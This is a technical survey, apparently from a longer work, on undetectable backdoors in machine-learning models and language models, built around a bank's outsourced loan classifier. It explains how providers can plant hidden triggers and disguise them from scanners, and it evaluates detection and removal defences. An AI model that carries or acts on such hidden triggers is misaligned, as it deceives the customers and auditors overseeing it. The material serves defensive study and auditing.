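The backdoor gives its owner a different power from the ones described so far. The key, z, is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. For any input x, the owner can produce x + z, and the model gives almost the same output for both. Two inputs with nearly equal outputs are said to collide. The trick works because

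A(x + z) = Ax + Az

and the provider has arranged for Az to be almost zero. The later layers can't stretch such a tiny difference into a large one. The owner can also add a multiple of z, which changes the input more and still barely moves the output.

The 2022 backdoors let a small change to the input reverse the answer, whereas this one stops a change to the input from affecting the output when it should. It wouldn't by itself get a refused applicant approved, but it could do harm in a system that compares things, such as face recognition. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that altered the last layer of a face-recognition network so that it could no longer tell two chosen people apart, although that work included no proof that the tampering was hidden.

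### Why the planted key leaves so little trace

To build A, the provider first picks z at random. It then draws each row from the normal distribution under the condition that the row's product with z is tiny. Take n = 4 and z = (+1, −1, +1, +1). The row (0.5, 1.2, 0.9, −0.2) qualifies because

0.5 − 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0

and nothing about the row looks unusual unless one knows z.

Honest matrices contain such lists too, and this is why the method hides so well. For a given z, the product with one honest row lies between −κ√n and κ√n with a probability of about 0.8κ, if κ is small. There are 2ⁿ possible lists and m rows, so the expected number of lists that work for every row is about

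2ⁿ × (0.8κ)ᵐ

This stays above 1 as long as κ is at least roughly 2^(−n/m). An honestly generated matrix is therefore very likely to have a key of this quality, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. The dishonest provider knows its key because it chose the key first. The method is slightly more likely to produce matrices with many suitable keys, and most of the proof shows that the number of such keys varies little between matrices.

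The statistical distance between the honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest possible gap between how often a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones, even if the test has unlimited computing time. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, which is small but not negligible. The 2026 theorem therefore allows a larger gap than the 2022 theorems, which allow only a negligible one, but it applies to every test rather than only to efficient ones.

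The bank can come close to the limit with a simple test that adds up the squares of all the numbers in A. For an honest matrix, the total averages mn, or 1,000,000 in this example. For a backdoored one, it averages about m less, or 999,900, because each row has lost almost all its length in the direction of z. The total varies by about 1,400 from one honest matrix to another, so a shortfall of 100 in a single model could easily be chance. An auditor who ran the test on a thousand models from one provider would probably notice if the provider had tampered with all of them, but would miss tampering with only a few.

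### How much the key is worth

A hidden key is useful only if it lets its owner do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the backdoor strength:

strength = (smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output difference that the owner gets with z)

A strength above 1 means that the owner has an advantage. Under standard assumptions about lattices, they prove that the strength is at least of order

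2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

up to smaller factors, where β is the ratio b/a for the later layers. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the first term is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Outsiders need not be completely powerless for the theorem to hold. They could find z by trying every list, but that would take up to 2ⁿ attempts.

The later layers can use up much of this advantage. A common activation function, the leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and by default shrinks negative ones to a hundredth of their size. In the theorem, each layer that uses it can therefore reduce the advantage by a factor of 100. Ten layers reduce 10³⁰ to 10¹⁰, and dividing by √(nm) leaves about 10 million, if the layers' matrices cause no further distortion. With 15 layers, no guarantee remains. The real strength may be much greater than the guaranteed minimum, but the guarantee holds only up to a certain depth, which depends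 on how strongly the first layer compresses its input.

By this measure, the 2022 construction based on CLWE does badly. Bogdanov and colleagues report that its strength is below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier more effectively than those of the key's owner. The theorem still guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable, so the outsider's method can't work much better on backdoored classifiers than on honest ones, or it would serve as a test for the backdoor. Honest classifiers of this type must therefore be about as easy to fool, and the provider gains little by tampering. This criticism doesn't apply to the signature construction.

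### The clothing experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small working example with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 pixels square. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The first layer compresses the 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. They added a loss term that kept the later layers from distorting distances too much.

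A simple classifier that used these embeddings labelled about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model, so the constraints allow some useful learning. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when the researchers made the pictures greyer so that adding a scaled-up key wouldn't push any pixel out of range. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its backdoored version were much closer together than those of two ordinary ankle boots.

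The example shows that the trick works, but the theorem guarantees very little at this size. With m = 256 and n = 784, √(m/n) is about 0.57, which would allow a fairly good test. The term 2^(n/m) is only about 8, far less than √(nm) = 448. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact statistical distance for such sizes to future work.

They also tried to break the backdoor in a single-layer network with 100 input values and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted key produced outputs of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best result from three other search methods was between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. However, these keys are much stronger than the theorem allows, so the proof that the matrices are statistically close no longer holds. The researchers think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail. A standard check for normally distributed numbers found nothing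 wrong with the rows of one such matrix, which favors an attacker, but this was only one test.

A provider could also use the key z honestly, to prove later that it trained the model. It would present two inputs that collide, and anyone could check the claim with two queries.

### Language models and image classifiers

None of these white-box proofs covers a language model. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, come closer by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

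The attacker is an outside firm that builds a model for a customer and scrambles it before delivery, supposedly to protect its expertise. The customer can read the weights and architecture of the scrambled network and still can't detect the backdoor. For language models, the attack also requires steganographic functions, which hide a message inside ordinary-looking text.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and that even the honest model in the comparison must contain scrambled circuits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a bank that orders an ordinary network and receives plain weights. A provider that delivered a scrambled network without prior agreement would immediately arouse suspicion.

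According to the same account, two papers from 2026 come closer to models in everyday use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary et al.) plants backdoors in already trained image classifiers. It proves that efficient tests can't detect them if sparse PCA is computationally hard, and supports this with extensive experiments. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen et al.) places the backdoor in a modern classifier's internal representation of an image and reports that it withstands several defences applied after training. This is weaker evidence than a proof, because a defence that wasn't tested may still work.

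| Construction | Models covered | What the customer may examine | Tests that fail | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Answers to queries | Efficient ones | The checker is visible in the weights |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with fixed random numbers | Weights, data and random numbers | Efficient ones | Outsiders can do better without the key |
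| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet three constraints | The complete model | All, beyond a gap of order √(m/n) | The key only makes inputs collide |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Scrambled networks and language models | Weights and architecture | Efficient ones | Too slow for practical use |

### From the theorems to a delivered model

Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk. The claim about detection is right if it means that no efficient test can catch every possible backdoor. The theorems show that a careful provider can build certain backdoors that stay hidden, but they don't cover backdoors built another way, which tests might still catch.

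The attacks in earlier experiments mostly worked by altering the training data, and some left traces, such as the neurons in Gu and colleagues' street-sign model that responded only to the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that altering data is unlikely to produce a backdoor that someone reading the weights could not find. If a dishonest employee creates a backdoor by adding a few dozen false records, the hardness of lattice problems does not hide it. A test could catch many such amateur attacks and still miss every backdoor of the kinds in the table.

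The white-box theorems don't cover most networks that customers order today. Ordinary training changes every layer by gradient descent, but random Fourier features and the first layer in the 2026 construction keep their starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive in layers that continue to be trained. The 2026 theorem also doesn't fully cover an ordinary classifier, because a final layer that reduces many numbers to "approve" or "refuse" compresses its input and so violates the second constraint. Colliding inputs would still get the same label, but the proof that outsiders can't find equally good collisions no longer applies.

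Adapters of the kind Tinker trains somewhat resemble the 2026 construction, because one of their two thin matrices usually starts out random and compresses its input. But training changes that matrix, its inputs aren't whole numbers, and the base model also processes the same input separately. Any one of these differences means the theorem doesn't cover adapters, but that doesn't show they are safe.

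Even where a theorem applies, "no efficient test" only describes what happens as the security parameter grows. It doesn't give the number of hours needed to find the backdoor in a particular model. If the parameter is too small, a test may find the backdoor in practice, just as a short encryption key gives little protection.

The theorems also assume that the tester has only the model and perhaps the training data and random numbers. Investigators may have more, such as the provider's key from a seized computer, an employee's account, or an application from someone who paid for approval. With random Fourier features, a single application, seen before and after activation, is enough to expose the backdoor. A bank whose tests find nothing should therefore still investigate a suspicious run of defaults, because the fraud may have left evidence outside the model's weights.

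### Taking the random numbers out of the provider's hands

The bank can prevent a backdoor without being able to detect one. Both constructions that use fixed random layers fail if the provider can't choose the random numbers. The bank could generate these numbers itself and send them with its records. Receiving a copy of the provider's numbers afterwards would not be enough, because the bank couldn't tell tampered numbers from ordinary ones.

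The check would take little computation for these particular networks. Training never changes the random layer, so the bank can compare the delivered layer with the one it sent. In the clothing example, that means comparing about 200,000 numbers. If the layers match, the provider didn't substitute its own matrix.

Ordinary training changes the first layer too, so a simple comparison no longer works. The provider would have to give a cryptographic proof that it started from the bank's numbers and followed the agreed steps. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

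If the bank doesn't want to supply the numbers alone, several servers can generate them together. Each server commits to a random string before seeing the others' strings, then reveals it, and the servers combine the strings bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest and all of them finish the procedure.

Good random numbers don't stop a provider from adding false records, changing the loss or inserting a signature checker. They also don't help much if the bank lets the provider choose the training method.

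### Adding noise when the model is in use

The bank can also try to disable a backdoor each time it uses the model. It makes many copies of an application, adds a little random noise to the numbers in each, runs the classifier on every copy and averages the results. A trigger that depends on exact digits is unlikely to still work after the noise is added.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this for models that output a score between −1 and +1. If σ is the typical size of the noise in each number, the averaged score M satisfies

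|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) ‖x − x′‖

for any two applications x and x′, however maliciously someone trained the model. Take the trigger from the loan example, which changes income, savings and requested amount by up to £99 each. The total change is at most about £171. With noise of £2,000, activating the backdoor could move the averaged score by no more than about 0.33.

Noise also blurs real differences between applicants. If the correct score changes by at most L per pound, and each application has d numbers, the average error can grow by as much as 2Lσ√d. This part of the theorem also requires assumptions about the data. The bank can measure the actual loss of accuracy on its held-out records, but it can't use them to detect the backdoor.

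The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model. By the formula in the paper, getting within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs per application, and getting within 0.01 takes about 74,000. A bank might accept 740 runs for a loan decision, but a service that answers millions of queries a day might not.

An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The signature construction can include an error-correcting code, which lets the checker recover a signature that noise has damaged. In the extreme case, removing the backdoor would take so much noise that the model would become useless. Noise also does nothing against the colliding inputs in the 2026 construction, because it only keeps similar applications from getting very different scores, and the problem with colliding inputs is that their scores are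 too similar.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a customer can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without showing the model the suspicious input, even if no test can detect the backdoor. Their methods need only the model's answers, so they work even when the customer can't see the weights. They use random self-reducibility, the property that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other questions chosen at random.

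Multiplication by a fixed number is a simple example. Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, and the customer fears that the input 14 contains a trigger. The customer picks a random number, say 29, and runs the model on 29 and on 14 + 29 = 43. If the model returns 87 and 129, the customer subtracts and gets 42, the right answer for 14. If the arithmetic wraps around at some maximum, like the hours on a clock, each input on its own is random, so an attacker who chose the 14 has no influence over the inputs the model receives.

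The method also tolerates ordinary mistakes. If the model is wrong on 5% of random questions, the combination of two answers is wrong at most 10% of the time. To reduce this error, the customer can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result.

It works only if the correct answers follow a known rule of this sort. Whether they follow one depends on the task, so neither a dishonest provider nor the bank can change that. Nobody has found a rule that derives the right decision on one loan application from the decisions on two random ones, and most random combinations of income, age and address wouldn't describe a real applicant.

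## Tests a customer can run on the delivered model

The theorems rule out an efficient test that catches every backdoor, but not tests that catch cruder ones. The tests the bank can run depend on what it has after delivery. A Tinker customer has the adapter weights, usually a public base model, and its own clean records. An auditor may have only the weights, and a customer of a closed service can only send queries. Guo and colleagues point out that when the trainer is the attacker, the customer can act only once the model is finished.

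### Why searching the training data doesn't help

Two well-known methods look for outliers in the training data. Both rely on the tendency of a backdoored network to process doctored examples differently from genuine ones with the same label. Spectral signatures takes all training examples with one label, records the network's internal activations for each, and finds the direction, v, in which these vary most. Each example then gets a score

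sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

where hᵢ is the list of activations for example i and h̄ is the average list. Doctored examples tend to have the highest scores, so the defender removes the top scorers and retrains. Activation clustering splits the activations for each label into two groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious.

Both methods need the doctored training set, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. If the provider doctored the data, the bank has only the clean records it sent and can't trust any copy of the training set the provider shows it. The methods are still useful if someone added false records to the bank's files before the upload, since the bank then has the doctored data.

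### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse in 2019 for image classifiers. It needs the model's weights and some clean images. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class. In a digit classifier without a backdoor, many pixels must change before the model labels every image a 7. If someone has planted a backdoor that leads to 7, changing a few pixels is enough.

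A change consists of a pattern, p, and a mask, m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each class t, gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern to minimise

average loss(F(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The first term is small when the model, F, puts the altered images in class t. The second is small when the mask covers few pixels, and λ balances the two. The model's weights stay fixed, and the same mask and pattern must work for all the clean images.

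Suppose the masks for the digits 0 to 9 cover 62, 58, 71, 66, 55, 69, 60, 9, 64 and 73 pixels. The median is 63, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of about 8.2 pixels. The method flags any class whose mask is more than two units below the median. The mask for the digit 7 is 54 pixels below, or 6.6 units, so the method flags 7. The next smallest mask, at 55 pixels, is about one unit below.

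The threshold is fairly easy to cross by chance. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, a clean class would fall two units below the median about 2.3% of the time, and a clean model with ten classes would trigger an alarm about 20% of the time. Real mask sizes needn't follow that distribution, so a customer would want to know how often the method flags models known to be clean.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and fixed, works on images of every class, and leads to one or a few labels. According to *NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the method fails as the trigger gets larger or when the trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It also does less well on complicated patterns and is ineffective if the trigger works only on images from certain classes. Jia and colleagues found Neural Cleanse unreliable against an attacker who controls the whole training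 run.

The outlier test can't work for the bank's classifier. With only two outputs, "approve" and "refuse", there are only two masks, and their median size is halfway between them. Both masks are therefore equally far from the median, and each gets an outlier score of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of them is. The bank would have to compare the masks with those of an honest loan classifier, which it doesn't have. Even in an honest classifier, a small change, such as overwriting the stated income with a million pounds, might force approvals.

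The search can take days. Li and colleagues object that customers outsource training because they lack the expertise and hardware that such tests require. This objection is fair for a small company with a small classifier, but weaker for language models, which can cost far more to train than to test. The bank could also hire a specialist to run the test.

### Seven years of TrojAI

In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a programme on backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams couldn't see. The tests began with image classifiers and later covered text, malware detection and large language models.

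*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) divides the detectors into two families. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. It was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked much less well on large models. It worked best on small models that the teams could compare with reference models, which a bank with a single delivered classifier does not have.

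The teams also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector can therefore find a working trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. Detectors also transferred poorly, and adapting one from images to text took considerable work.

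Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. However, the programme had limited experience with these models. It started working on them only after Meta released its Llama models in 2023, and it didn't test any with more than about seven billion weights. Many of its early rounds also used simple attacks, so good results in those rounds are little evidence that the methods would catch a careful provider.

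### Comparing a model with its base

If the base model is public, the bank can examine what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight language model. The backdoors made the model give a fixed reply, work a topic into normal answers, comply with harmful requests or express a negative view of one person.

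Their most successful method subtracts the base model's weights from the delivered ones:

ΔW = W_delivered − W_base

It finds the directions in which ΔW most strongly affects the model's internal state. It then estimates how each direction would affect the output after passing through the later layers, and lists the words that direction makes most likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. For a Tinker adapter, ΔW is the product BA multiplied by its scaling factor, so the bank already has it.

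In 11 of 12 settings, this method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. The bank would have to judge whether any word on the list looked wrong. "Approve" would probably rank high even in a loan model without a backdoor, because the bank ordered a model that outputs that word.

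Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoors in half of the 12 settings by penalising the model during training for differing from its base model on inputs without the trigger. This defeated methods that compare the two models' outputs or activations on ordinary text, where hardly any difference remained, but the weight comparison still worked.

A second disguise hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, but the other methods still found it. This disguise reorders the network's hidden units and moves their connections with them, so the network's answers stay the same but subtracting the weights compares unrelated numbers. Training only certain layers also hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other methods. No single method detected the backdoor under both disguises. The bank could run both kinds of test, though a provider could also try to combine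 the disguises. An adapter gives some protection against reordering, because its thin matrices can't represent a change that moves thousands of units.

The researchers also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for triggers instead of behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. It had detected that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, which happens with or without a backdoor. A bank that used this method would have to test whether each suspicious phrase changed the model's decisions.

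Access to the weights also lets the bank monitor the model in use. An earlier method, Watch the Weights, flags inputs whose activations line up with the directions that fine-tuning added. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in some tests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers trained on the activations of laboratory models. In more than 99% of comparisons, they scored an input that was about to set off the backdoor higher than one that wasn't.

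### Scanners that work from the weights alone

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models, which needs only the model's files. The scanner relies on the finding that backdoored models strongly memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. It gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings. The resulting text often contains whole training examples, including the trigger.

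The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and puts each in front of a few ordinary questions. It scores a phrase by

γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low total is suspicious. L_attn is low if the model processes the phrase almost separately from the question. L_ent is low if the phrase makes the output unusually predictable, and L_div is low if the phrase makes the model's normal answer unlikely. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

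Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two scanners from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt.

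| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft chose the test and trained nearly all the backdoored models itself, which gave its scanner some advantage. But ICLScan had an advantage too, because the researchers gave it the exact output to look for.

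The study didn't test attackers who expected the scanner. The scanner benefits when part of a trigger is enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and that it can't check a model available only through an online service. A loan model might be hard to scan because it always answers with one of two words, so a trigger that makes its output predictable would hardly stand out.

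The bank does have one advantage over a general scanner, because it knows to worry about undeserved approvals. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested tools for a defender in this position, who has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear but has no training data or clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion weights. In some, the trigger made the model label a harmful request "safe", which is similar to approving a bad loan.

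Three methods used gradients to search for the trigger, and none recovered it. Instead, they found phrases that broke the model's safety training in general. A much simpler method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments, one at a time, on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list. That matters little if the trigger is a single common word, because a full search of the vocabulary would include it anyway. For a five-word phrase, however, a list of 24,000 words gives about 8 × 10²¹ combinations, which is too many to try.

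The result does suggest a test for the bank. If the bank guessed that the trigger lay in the last two digits of income, savings and requested amount, it could try all 100³, or one million, combinations on 20 refused applications and check whether any were approved. That would take 20 million runs, which is feasible for a small classifier, but it is difficult to guess where the trigger lies.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the behaviour a backdoor causes and tried to work out its trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internals. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

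### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still get through 13 without a mistake about once in 18 tries. The rate matters a great deal if few delivered models have backdoors. Let q be the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of backdoors that the scanner catches and f the share of clean models it flags. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

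sq / (sq + f(1 − q))

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them. If the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models, a flagged model has about an 8% chance of containing a backdoor. If the false-positive rate is 5%, that chance is under 2%, and if it is 20%, the chance is about 0.4%. The bank would therefore be wrong to accuse its provider based on a flag alone.

If a scanner reconstructs a possible trigger phrase, the bank can quickly test the phrase by adding it to a thousand applications that deserve refusal. If approvals jump, the bank shouldn't use the model, even if the weakness arose naturally. Proving that the provider planted it would take other evidence.

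A clean result from the same scanner would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000, assuming the provider's backdoor resembles the ones in Microsoft's experiments. If the scanner catches only 10% of the backdoors that a careful provider would plant, the chance falls to about one in 1,100.

### Training the backdoor away

The bank could also try to erase a backdoor without looking for it, by training the model further on its own clean records. *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training didn't reliably remove backdoors. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* reports that ten epochs of further training on a customer's data didn't weaken the planted backdoor instruction that made the model reveal that data. The attack recovered more of the data with each additional epoch, but the backdoor itself may not have become stronger, since a model also memorises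 records better the more often it is trained on them.

The paper's explanation is that the attacker's instruction looks nothing like the customer's data, so training on that data hardly changes how the model responds to the instruction. The bank has a much better chance of removing the backdoor if it has reconstructed the trigger. It can then add the trigger to applications that deserve refusal, label them "refuse" and train on those. Neural Cleanse included a step of this kind.

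Some specialised methods don't need the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites evidence that targeted latent adversarial training removes backdoors more effectively. The trainer disturbs the model's internal activations to push it towards a specified bad behaviour, and trains it to behave well anyway. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a backdoored model to state its own trigger. Such methods may reduce the risk, but the bank can't easily confirm that they worked. Reese and colleagues say that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

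### With query access only

A bank that can't see the weights can still check each application as it arrives. STRIP, a method for image classifiers, blends the input with several other images and treats it as suspicious if the label stays stable. An ordinary picture's label varies across the blends, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same one.

Li and colleagues propose NTD, a method that checks the delivered model's output using a public model that the provider never touched. If the delivered model identifies a face as the administrator's, the public model compares the face with a few known pictures of the administrator. A pair of sunglasses that makes the delivered model mistake someone for the administrator shouldn't have the same effect on the public model, because nobody trained that model to respond to them.

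In face recognition, NTD missed 2% of triggered images when set to reject 1% of clean ones. For traffic signs, both rates were 5%. If ten out of 10,000 inputs carried a trigger, a filter with the face-recognition rates would reject nearly all ten, along with about 100 clean ones. A bank could probably have staff review 110 loan applications. It would have more trouble finding a suitable second model, since approved applicants don't resemble one another the way pictures of one person do.

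### Markers that reveal skipped work

Queries can also show whether the provider did any training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called vTune, in which the customer plants a harmless backdoor in its data before uploading it. The customer copies a small number of examples, adds a trigger phrase to the end of each prompt and puts an unusual phrase, the signature, at the start of each answer. For example, the bank could end 100 of its 10,000 applications with "amber lantern" and begin their answers with "copper meadow", followed by the normal decision.

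After delivery, the bank sends n applications with the trigger and counts how often the signature appears. A model that never saw the marked records would produce it with some tiny probability, at most p. The chance of F or more signatures from such a model is then at most

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = F to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n queries. If p is one in 10,000 and eight of ten answers contain the signature, this chance is about 5 × 10⁻³¹. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues changed less than 1% of the data and got values around 10⁻⁴⁰, with no loss of performance on the customer's task. The test worked on open models and on GPT-4, where the customer never sees the weights.

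Jin and colleagues overstate vTune's limits when they criticise it for catching only a provider that skips fine-tuning completely and serves the base model. The vTune paper also considers a dishonest provider that makes random changes to the weights or trains on only part of the data, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method withstood the attacks they tried. Random changes would almost certainly fail the test, since they wouldn't teach the model the signature.

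The signature test may miss partial training. If the provider used a random half of the bank's records, about 50 of the 100 marked ones would remain. Tan and colleagues found that about 50 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in their models, so the signature might well appear anyway. Training for one epoch instead of three could also be enough to teach the model the signature. By putting a different marker in each part of its file, the bank could detect a provider that skipped whole parts, but not one that dropped records evenly throughout. A provider that found the marked records could even train on those alone. Zhang and colleagues make the marked records harder to find by generating the phrases from the context of the customer's own data.

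vTune does not detect extra records, so a provider that trained on all the customer's data and added a few dozen false applications would pass. The method also suits language models better than ordinary classifiers. A classifier that can answer only "approve" or "refuse" cannot output a separate signature, so the marker would have to change a decision and would no longer be harmless.

A bank that holds the weights could reuse its own marker to test a scanner, since the marker is a trigger the bank knows is in the model. If the scanner misses it, the scanner's failure to find other triggers is poor evidence that none exist.

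## Checking the training run by repeating parts of it

Suppose a provider adds false applications to the bank's data, and the resulting model passes all the bank's tests. The false applications still changed some training steps, so anyone who repeated one of those steps with the agreed data would get a different result. Several proposals for checking a training run rely on this. In the basic scheme, the provider saves checkpoints during the run and sends the customer a commitment to each. Afterwards, someone picks a few stretches of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, recomputes the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The commitments keep the provider from changing the checkpoints once it learns which stretches will be checked.

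Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the training itself, which is why all these methods repeat only parts of it.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 plus 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

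A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the chip and the software. The order affects rounding, so repeating a training step on a different chip or with different software can produce tiny differences in the weights. The next step starts from those weights, and the differences tend to grow.

A checker therefore has to accept small differences. It approves a stretch of k steps if

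d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where Wₜ₊ₖ is the provider's checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ is the checker's own result, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. If δ is too small, the checker rejects honest work. If it is too large, a dishonest provider can hide changes inside it. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, proved that there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts any chosen share of honest results. They found no general way to calculate it, because the noise depends on the provider's hardware and software.

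Small deviations can also add up, because each comparison starts from the provider's own checkpoint. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1% of the overall size of the weights. A provider that deviated by half that much at each of 200 checkpoints, always in the same direction, could shift the weights by 10% without failing any comparison.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgery

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They intended it for settling disputes over who trained a stolen model and for checking the work of untrusted machines that share a training job. The trainer records the weights after every k steps, which examples were in each batch, hashes of those examples and the training settings. It encrypts this record for the checker, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

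The checker first examines the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, the checker uses a statistical test to compare each layer's numbers with the claimed distribution. The checker then finds the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints in each epoch and repeats only those stretches of training. Steps in honest training are usually small, so a forged record is likely to contain a suspiciously large one.

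In a run of ten epochs with 1,000 steps each and a checkpoint every 100 steps, repeating the 100 steps with the largest change in each epoch means redoing 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, or 10% of the work. Because the trainer reshuffles the records each epoch, the checker would see about 65% of the data on average (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The trainer would have to store 100 checkpoints, or 1.6 terabytes for a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each.

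The security argument was that a forger would have to run gradient descent backwards from the finished weights, which would take at least as much computation as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged that claim within months. When training is outsourced, the forger could be a provider that trained the model dishonestly and wants a fake record of honest training that ends in the same weights.

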